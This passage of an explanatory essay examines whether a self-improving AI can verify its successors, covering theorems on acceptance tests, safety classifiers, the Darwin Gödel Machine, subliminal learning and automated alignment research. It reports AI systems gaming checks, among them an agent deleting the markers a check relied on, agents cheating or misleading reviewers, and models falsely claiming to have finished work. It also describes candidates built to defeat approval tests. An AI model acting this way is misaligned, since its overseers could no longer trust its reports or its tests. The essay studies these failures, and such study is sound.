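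Researchers have also studied how much an AI has to know about its future self. A 2025 proof about tiling assumes that the AI knows its future self will choose the best action available. The online note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows a small error in that knowledge and argues that the error adds to the final result without growing. The note acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee tiling, because the error also has to shrink to zero as the AI learns.

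### Evidence instead of proof

Real AI systems and people act without waiting for a proof. Mathematicians use arithmetic without deriving its consistency from arithmetic itself. A firm judges a new accountant by her exam results, her references and her first few months of work. An AGI could judge its successor by similar evidence, which Löb's theorem doesn't rule out.

Zhang and colleagues find that practical self-improving systems, including several named after the Gödel machine, have already replaced that machine's proofs with statistical estimates and test scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but depends on outside tests and on standards that people set.

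So Löb's theorem doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible or unwise. But an AGI that gives up on proof still has to decide what evidence would justify trusting its successor. It can check the successor's answers to problems it can solve or verify itself, but much of the reason for building the successor is to get answers it can't check.

An AGI also needs evidence about the successors that its successor will build. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied programming agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement. An AGI that picked the candidate with the highest score might therefore pick one that would lead to worse successors in later generations.

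Some arguments fall short of proof but give more than a list of test results. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) examines a common kind of reasoning that treats two facts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Mathematicians use it to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so if the two numbers in a pair were unrelated, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². This suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. But the same reasoning suggests that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, which is false because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime.

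An AGI might check a successor with two programs, each of which misses 1% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 1 time in 10,000. If the programs were trained on the same data, they may have the same blind spots, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. To prove the lower rate, the AGI would have to rule out every such connection in advance. To estimate the rate, it could start by assuming there is no connection and revise the estimate if it finds one.

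Christiano and colleagues want to turn this reasoning into a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and produces a best guess about the claim. They list six properties such a program should have, but they know of no program that has all six. They also expect that a valid new argument would sometimes make even a good program's estimate worse. An AGI using such a program therefore couldn't assume that each new argument about its successor would bring its estimate closer to the truth.

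## Can tests decide which self-modifications are safe to accept?

An AGI that changed itself thousands of times would have little time to weigh each change, so it would probably rely on an *acceptance test*, an automatic check that approves or rejects a proposed self-modification. Developers already use similar checks in some automated research systems, where one model proposes new code and a second model or a fixed set of tests decides whether to keep it. Two preprints from 2026, posted before peer review, present theorems about how good such a test can be.

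### A program that does the opposite

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an AI as a program *p* and its proposed replacement as a program *q*. Each program has a true score, J, which measures how good it is, whether or not anyone can calculate it. An acceptance test reads both programs, always finishes, and either approves or rejects the replacement. The test is *sound* if it approves only improvements, meaning replacements for which J(q) > J(p), and *complete* if it approves all of them.

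No test is both, even when the score is very simple. Let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. The proof runs:

1. Suppose a sound and complete test exists. Let *p* be a program that just outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program *q* that runs the test on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*. If the test approves, *q* outputs 0. If the test rejects, *q* outputs 1.
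3. If the test approves *q*, then *q* scores 0, which is no better than *p*. So the test isn't sound.
4. If the test rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, which is better than *p*. So the test isn't complete.
5. The test always does one or the other, so it can't be both sound and complete.

*Kleene's recursion theorem* lets *q* hand its own code to the test in step 2, which might otherwise seem circular. By the theorem, for any mechanical way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version. Here the rewriting turns any program *e* into "run the test on *e*, then do the opposite of what the verdict calls for", so the program *q* in step 2 exists.

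This is the same trick that Contrary used against the halting procedure. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that once *p* is fixed, their result is close to Rice's theorem. But their proof also produces a specific candidate that defeats the test. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as programs don't all get the same score. They also wrote their three main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the main uncertainty is how well the assumptions describe real systems.

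Nobody would want to build *q*, because it does well only when the test rejects it. An AI that could predict the test's verdict would have a motive to look good until it was approved and then behave badly, but no obvious motive to behave well after a rejection. A developer could reject every candidate that might run or predict the test. The resulting test could still be sound, although it would reject some improvements along with *q*.

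### Searching, randomising and hiding

An AGI needs only one good successor, so it doesn't have to judge every possible one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that reads the code that generates a list of proposed successors and returns an improvement whenever the list contains one. A similar trick defeats this search too. Let the first proposal be a program that works out what the search will return, outputs 0 if the search returns that first proposal, and outputs 1 otherwise. Let every other proposal be a copy of *p*. If the search returns the first proposal, it has picked a non-improvement. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, and the search has returned either nothing or a useless copy of *p*.

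Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any proposal. If the test always finishes, however the coins land, a second program could work through every possible sequence of flips and adopt the more common verdict. That program would be a sound and complete test without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

Keeping the test secret makes *q* much harder to write, but the program still exists, so the universal guarantee fails. The secret may also leak, since an AI that sees enough approvals and rejections can learn to predict them. Moser and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker. That may be all a developer needs, since a defence can be useful without stopping every possible attacker.

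They also remark that their theorems don't cover a test that consults a human, because a person isn't a computer program, but this doesn't show that a person would judge better. If a computer can simulate a brain, a program could in principle simulate the human reviewer and do the opposite of what she recommends. No realistic candidate could do that, but human reviewers also make mistakes for more ordinary reasons. For example, the individual human judges that Carro and colleagues tested were often wrong even after reading a debate.

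### What a time limit restores

The guarantee holds again if the test ignores everything that happens after a deadline. If a program's score counts only what it does within *T* steps, the list of proposals is finite, and generating each proposal has a time limit, a search program can run each candidate for *T* steps and return the first one that scores higher than *p*. This search always finishes, and it finds an improvement if the list contains one.

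The program *q* is no longer a problem because it can't run the search in time. The search includes running *q* for *T* steps, so it takes more than *T* steps. A program that waited for the result would exceed the time limit and score 0, so not choosing it would be correct. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the search can calculate them in advance.

But this guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues show how far it can depart from the true one. Suppose the accounting AI has ten tasks and the test allows one minute for each. The original version does all ten correctly but takes slightly more than a minute every time, so its measured score is 0. Each update then makes one task fast and breaks another:

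| Updates approved | Correct within a minute | Correct but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test approves all five updates, and each approval is correct by the test's own standard. Over those updates, the AI goes from doing everything correctly to doing only half of it correctly. No candidate in this chain runs the test or tries to deceive anyone. A stricter rule against lowering the measured result on any single task wouldn't catch the problem, because each task that breaks was already scoring zero.

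The example is artificial. A test that scores a perfect accountant at zero has a badly chosen time limit, and the proof doesn't show how often real updates would follow this pattern. But much useful work has benefits that appear only after a test is over. An accounting AI could work faster if it stopped keeping records that nobody will need until an audit three years later.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. With two minutes per task, the original version would score 10 and the latest one 5, so anyone who had kept the original would easily see the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of longer tests. Some effects also take too long to appear in any practical test.

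### Why a cautious classifier approves so little

Real tests also make statistical mistakes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies *classifiers*, programs that measure some features of a proposed change and guess from them whether it is safe. He requires that over an endless series of changes, the false-approval rates (the chance at each step of approving an unsafe change) add up to a finite total. He also requires that the approval rates for safe changes add up to infinity, so that improvement never stops.

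The first demand rules out a constant error rate, which would let an unsafe change through sooner or later. So the classifier has to become stricter over time. But safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose the classifier gives each change a safety rating, and the ratings form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, with unsafe changes averaging 0 and safe ones averaging 1. Scrivens would call this a *separation* of 1. With a pass mark of 2.33, the classifier approves 1% of unsafe changes and 9.2% of safe ones. To approve only one unsafe change in a million, it has to raise the pass mark to 4.75, and then it approves only 87 safe changes in a million.

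In general, if δ is the false-approval rate, the share of safe changes that the classifier approves is at most

C × δ^β,

where C and β are constants that depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. Suppose δ falls as 1/n² at step *n*. The limit on safe approvals then falls as 1/n^(2β). If β is more than one half, as it can be for the bell curves, these shares add up to a finite total even over infinitely many steps. Improvement therefore dries up.

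The next table assumes a *risk budget* of 1, meaning that the false-approval rates add up to 1 over the whole series. A classifier does best by spreading this risk evenly. Scrivens compares the classifier with a verifier, a test that approves a change only when it can prove the change safe, and assumes that the verifier can prove this for half of the safe changes.

| Steps | False-approval rate per step | Share of safe changes approved | Classifier's approvals | Verifier's approvals |
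|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 | 500,000 |

The totals count approvals as if every proposal were safe. A risk budget of 1 is also generous, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the classifier would have a 63% chance of approving at least one.

The classifier's total does keep growing, though very slowly. Scrivens acknowledges an exception to his impossibility theorem, which requires the risk to fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some *p* greater than 1. If the risk falls only slightly faster than 1/n, the total risk can still be finite, and the best classifier may keep approving improvements for ever instead of stalling.

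In a companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both demands. One approved 42% of the safe changes but also 37% of the unsafe ones, and another, which he retrained during the run, rejected everything after step 42. For three other simulated robots, the separations were below 0.1, far worse than the 1 in the table.

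These classifiers used only the network's numbers to classify a change, not the robot's behavior. When Scrivens gave several other tests access to full simulations, two of them approved safe changes and no unsafe ones. He discounts this result because those tests in effect ran the slow safety check that a quick test is supposed to replace. That is a fair objection to their speed, but a developer deciding whether to release a powerful successor might gladly accept the delay.

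### Small steps from a safe place

Scrivens's verifier checks how far a change moves a system's settings from the original ones. Suppose a robot never comes within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, and changing its settings by one unit can shift its path by at most 10 metres. A change of less than 0.03 units then shifts its path by less than 30 centimetres, so it can't cause a collision. All the settings within that distance of the original form a "ball" of safe settings. The verifier approves any change that stays inside the ball, which it can check with a single quick calculation.

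Scrivens concludes that tests for self-improving AI should verify changes instead of classifying them, but the two methods are less distinct than this suggests. Checking the distance is also a yes-or-no rule based on a feature of the change, so his theorem would apply to it if safe and unsafe changes overlapped at every distance. They don't overlap inside the ball, because it contains no unsafe changes. A classifier that used the same distance could follow the same rule, so the verifier's advantage comes from having a region where every change is known to be safe.

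That region may be tiny. In the robot experiments, fewer than one in a million changes of the size the classifiers had to judge fell inside the ball. The verifier reached its high approval rates on changes about 30 times smaller. Comparing 87 approvals with 500,000 therefore means comparing a classifier that judges large, risky changes with a verifier that judges small ones, so the totals don't show which system would improve more.

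Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He first gave it a short round of extra training that adjusted 147,456 numbers. He then made random changes to these numbers, 50 inside the ball and 100 outside. All 50 changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of those outside. The verifier approved only the 50 inside the ball, or 35.2% of the 142 safe changes.

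That percentage depends on how many changes he chose to sample from each side. If he had sampled 100 from each, with the same results, it would have been 52%. "Safe" here meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after the extra training. A model could pass that test and still give useful instructions for a crime. Scrivens also estimated how sensitive the model was to changes, using 100 random probes and a fivefold safety factor, so he hasn't proved that there are no false approvals.

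A single ball allows only limited progress. In one of the robot experiments, the best route within the ball improved performance by 2.95% and used up 95% of the radius. To go further, the system has to move to a new safe point and work out a new ball around it. Scrivens says that chains of these balls allow unbounded safe self-improvement.

His own results are mixed. For a simulated robot arm in open space, each of ten successive balls raised the reward, and the safety margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61. When he added obstacles, the margin in a typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, the balls shrank with it, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball. In one of the five runs with obstacles, the verifier approved 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, so the estimates behind the balls must have been wrong.

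Even an endless chain of balls may allow only limited progress. If each ball had half the radius of the one before, the system could never get further from its starting point than twice the first radius. Progress is open-ended only if the safety margins stop shrinking, which depends on where the improvements lead. If an AI's best improvements all lie close to the edge of what is safe, its progress will become very slow.

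Each new ball also needs a separate check that its centre is safe, because the distance rule can't establish that. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model defined by 7.6 billion numbers, the first safety check used ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. When Scrivens used 50 prompts, the check rejected 20 of 49 proposed new centres, and the final model didn't fully pass it. So the balls reduce how many safety checks are needed, but they don't replace them. The method also compares two versions of the same network number by number, so it can't judge a successor with a different design.

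### Paying for more evidence

The limit of 87 approvals assumes that the evidence about each change never improves. If the classifier could average 25 ratings of each change, with independent errors, the separation would rise from 1 to 5. At a false-approval rate of one in a million, it would then approve about 60% of safe changes, or 600,000 in a million steps, which is more than the verifier would approve. If the errors have a common cause, repeating the ratings won't help.

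*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this kind, replacing the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence. The test compares the new version with the current one on fresh examples and approves the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. The standard rises with each attempt. If the AI accepts a 5% chance of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement, the first attempt may use 2.5% of that risk, the second about 0.8%, the third about 0.4%, and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are.

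The amount of evidence needed grows slowly as the standard rises. Suppose a change improves the average score by 10 percentage points and the AI wants a 90% chance of approving it. By one of Wu's formulas, about 2,400 comparisons are enough on the first attempt, and just under 10,000 on the millionth. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a certain kind of fixed limit on the evidence per attempt, the number of approvals is finite even over an endless series of attempts. They add that safe systems don't all have to stop improving, because a system can gather more evidence as it goes.

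The test was tried on a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation. When the program adopted changes after only a quick check, it made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the full test it made none, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary statistical test that applied the same standard every time did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In a short trial on an image-recognition network, the test approved one update that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected the next, which had seemed slightly better during development but showed no gain on fresh samples. Two decisions are too few to show whether the error rate stays low over a long series.

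Requiring each version to be strictly better than the last also avoids a problem that Jean Feng and colleagues studied in medical software in 2021. If regulators approve any update that is not much worse than the version before, small losses accumulate. Twenty updates that each make a program 1% worse leave it about 18% worse.

A statistical certificate covers average performance on a chosen measure, so an approved update could raise the average while adding a rare disaster. The AI must also be unable to change the test or its records, since a modification that rewrote the test could make it approve anything. An AGI that wanted to replace its test with a better one would therefore need some other reason to trust the replacement, as it would if it replaced its proof checker.

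Two later preprints apply related tests to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, reports that his system's additions raised the number of software problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model, and from 29 to 34 with another. He notes that such a test can only select among behaviours the fixed model already produces. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, conclude that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far agents can reliably improve in this way.

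The theorems rule out an automatic test that always finishes and judges every conceivable successor correctly. An AGI could still use a test that misses some improvements, ignores effects after a deadline, or has a small chance of error that the AGI chose in advance. Whether such a test would be good enough depends on what the AGI can measure. It can score speed and accuracy fairly easily on a sample of tasks, but a successor's goals are harder to score because the successor might behave well only during the test.

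## What happens to goals and behaviour when today's systems change themselves or train others?

Nobody has an AGI to experiment on, but researchers can study weaker systems that rewrite their own code, learn from their own records or train other models. Most results concern behaviour because it is easier to measure than goals.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would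 take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies are measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. AI can also write a large share of the code while making few of the decisions, because the person who chooses the next experiment may write no code at all. More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only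 two cases, and stronger models have come out since.

A self-sustaining loop in AI research should speed up progress, because each better model would help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration. But an early loop might not produce a clear acceleration either. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster.

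Conitzer tried a small version of the self-improvement loop. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, using only the computing power available to an ordinary user. The AI did this without further help and found some improvements when he asked for them. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, as he expected with so little computing power. He concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but this doesn't establish that it can come up with radically new ideas.

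Self-improvement loops without outside feedback have tended to stall. In their paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which a model criticised and revised its own answers. The gains levelled off after a few rounds, and without an outside check the revisions often made the answers worse. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A second danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original human data. Zhang's team finds no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

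### An agent that rewrites its own code

One research system has come fairly close. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of its past versions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
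3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools, such as a way to change one passage of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When the researchers had the original agent do all the rewriting, the gains tapered off early. This suggests the later agents were better at both ordinary programming and improving agents.

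Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A test that approved only strict improvements, like the statistical test in the previous section, would have rejected both, and the system might never have produced the best agent.

The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Critics of Salib recommend this kind of improvement, with better tools around an unchanged model, to an AI trying to keep its goals. Salib expects such changes to achieve less than riskier ones, but here they more than doubled both scores. They also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. The underlying model's abilities still limit the gains, and the designers left retraining it for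 later work.

The measured score still diverged from the true one when the model itself was left unchanged. In a separate run meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, one version got a perfect score by removing, against its instructions, the markers the check relied on.

### Learning from experience

An agent can also change by keeping notes on what worked. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of several agents before and after they learned from their own experience. One was a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then added those strategies to its instructions and asked it to write harmful software.

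| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases after learning, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Nobody had tried to corrupt it, and its network had not changed, so deleting the notes restores the original agent.

Self-training is harder to undo because it changes the network. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves programming problems and trained on their own attempts, and all of them became less safe. In two cases the researchers checked safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, and it declined gradually throughout. Some of these models were base models, which typically have had little training in refusing requests, so they had less safety to lose than a finished product. But an agent trained to operate a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided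 fraudulent websites at the start, then stopped doing both.

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from success. Shao's team wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a service agent's records showed that customers who received refunds left good ratings, so the agent began offering refunds to people who hadn't asked for them. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases, though GPT-5 did so least often. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

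The accounting AI could go wrong in the same way. If suppliers thanked it whenever it paid early, it might write notes that led it to pay disputed invoices at once. It would still describe its goal as serving the firm, and its network would be unchanged. An AGI that checked its successor only by comparing their networks would miss this kind of change, because the successor's behaviour would also depend on the notes it had since written.

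### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When one model trains another, the second can pick up traits that appear nowhere in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer containing something other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats far more often than it did before training.

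Suppose turning up one dial in a network makes it both favour cats and write slightly more sevens. Training a student with the same network to write more sevens turns up that dial, so the student comes to favour cats too. In a different network, the dial for sevens might have nothing to do with cats.

Let *d* be the small difference between the teacher's internal numbers and the student's, and let *J* describe how sensitive the outputs are to each of those numbers. The two models' outputs then differ by about *Jd*. One small training step to reduce the square of this difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of that direction with *d*, which is positive if the two directions broadly agree, is |*Jd*|². This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal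 Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that the theory assumes a single step and a student that starts close enough to the teacher.

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models only if they shared a *base model*, the network from which developers make several finished versions. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models whose histories they could compare. They counted the students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group. The gains below are increases in the probability of naming that animal.

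| Student's relation to the teacher | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the effect is much weaker without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while one of Meta's Llama models did so in only a few percent.

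The effect can also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it adds a small adjustable part to a network and leaves the rest unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before any training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training a whole network, but a much weaker one. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but nobody has established how strong it is in the training that large developers use.

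Teachers can pass on behaviour this way as well as tastes in animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. They altered a teacher so that it tried to cheat every time, then had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its numbers did so for 23.5% of such requests and never for requests with a man's name. The students always showed the behaviour less strongly than their teachers did.

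Subliminal learning could help an AI that wants its successor to resemble it. Salib's metal-bending AI can't pass on its real goal because it can't find that goal among billions of numbers. If subliminal learning transmitted goals as well as preferences, the AI wouldn't have to find it. It could start the successor as a copy of itself and train the copy to imitate it on almost any text, and the copy might pick up some of the goal.

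But the method works best on a copy of the AI, which already has its goals. A much more capable successor might have a new base model, and then little would pass across. The AI also can't choose what it passes on through imitation. The successor could inherit a bad habit that the AI wanted to leave behind, even if every mention of the habit were deleted from the training text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also drift towards traits similar to the teacher's, so a successor might end up with a similar goal instead of the intended one.

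Having the successor write its own training text doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment passed to student models that wrote all the text themselves while the teacher model only scored their words. This also matters for human developers, who increasingly use one model to grade or train the next. A misaligned model could pass on its faults without planning to, and people reading the training text might see nothing wrong.

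### Can AI align other AI?

The alignment problem might be easier if AI systems did much of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

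Three to five tests measured each fault. A method's score on each test was how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so an improvement from 40% to 70% scored 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. Scores of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one test.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by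 luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They see a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and agents search for methods.

The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

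One of their experiments more closely resembles an AGI training its successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and gave the early Opus an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

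This is encouraging for the idea that each AI could align a slightly stronger one in a chain. But the step was very small, since the two models score 156 and 158 on Epoch's index, a gap that developers currently cover in about two months. The experiment's score also covers only the ten chosen faults. And Sonnet 5 was working towards Anthropic's standard of good behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have passed on goals of its own.

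### The errors nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that such a chain would stay reliable. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their argument applies even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research:

1. Each AI helps people estimate the chance that the next one is secretly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next one, and it helps to judge its own successor.
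2. Nobody can safely give an AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much those prove.
3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. An AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.
4. So an estimate can look convincing and still be badly wrong, and people may find out only after they have deployed a misaligned system.

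Combining correct research can also lead to a wrong conclusion, because papers can share blind spots, as two fault-checking programs can. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI is safe, and all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, all ten could be wrong together 1 time in 20. Papers by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

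Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. They grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but worry about what happens when the work becomes too hard for people to check.

Human researchers also make mistakes that go unnoticed at first, but science has usually corrected them eventually. Bowkis's team argues that alignment research may not have enough time for this, and that an AI's errors will be harder to spot because they don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. These are good reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how much worse automated research would be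 than human research.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen's team limits its claim to faults that people already know how to measure, and cites Bowkis on the rest. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much of the danger comes from faults that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues suggest training a program to predict new faults from those of earlier models, which would help if future faults resemble past ones. They also expect alignment research to get slower, because a method that takes half an hour to test allows hundreds of attempts, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Capabilities might then improve faster than alignment methods.

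Conitzer objects to fully automating alignment research. He argues that building the final version of the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people do, and that nobody would be in a position to correct the system if it weren't aligned with humanity. He allows for one possible exception, an AI that could faithfully simulate people and consult them, but that isn't feasible today.

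His point doesn't count against partial automation, and he thinks some help from AI is a good idea. But people could also give up control without formally handing it over. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges may already hesitate to overrule a simple program in a familiar kind of case, so an engineer might find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's account of an even more capable AI. The engineer's approval would then do little to make the process safer.

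### Systems without lasting goals of their own

The argument about AGI assumes a system that has goals, keeps them over time and cares whether its successor shares them. None of these experiments used such a system. People chose the tests that the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to pass. Chen's agents began each round in a fresh session, carrying over only a file of notes, and worked towards a score the researchers had defined. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did pursue an aim for more than two days, but it apparently concerned the test they had been given.

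The preferences these systems do have can be unstable. Nief's student model favoured wolves under one set of instructions but hardly at all without them. A few pages of notes made Shao's programming agent far more willing to write harmful software. It's unclear which of these dispositions, if any, such a system would try to preserve.

Today's systems also lack the access to themselves that the argument requires. According to Zhang's team, no current language model has been shown to have a complete description of itself or full authority to change itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code around its model but not the model itself. Claude Sonnet 5 could write training examples for Opus 4.8, but it had no part in deciding whether Anthropic released the result.

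An AI with no lasting goals loses nothing if its successor turns out differently, so it has no alignment problem of its own. Its makers still do, because they want each system to stay safe through the next round of changes, and in Shao's experiments the systems often didn't. An AI that is indifferent to its successor's goals also has no reason of its own to hold back from building it.

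## Would an AGI that could not control its successor refrain from building it?

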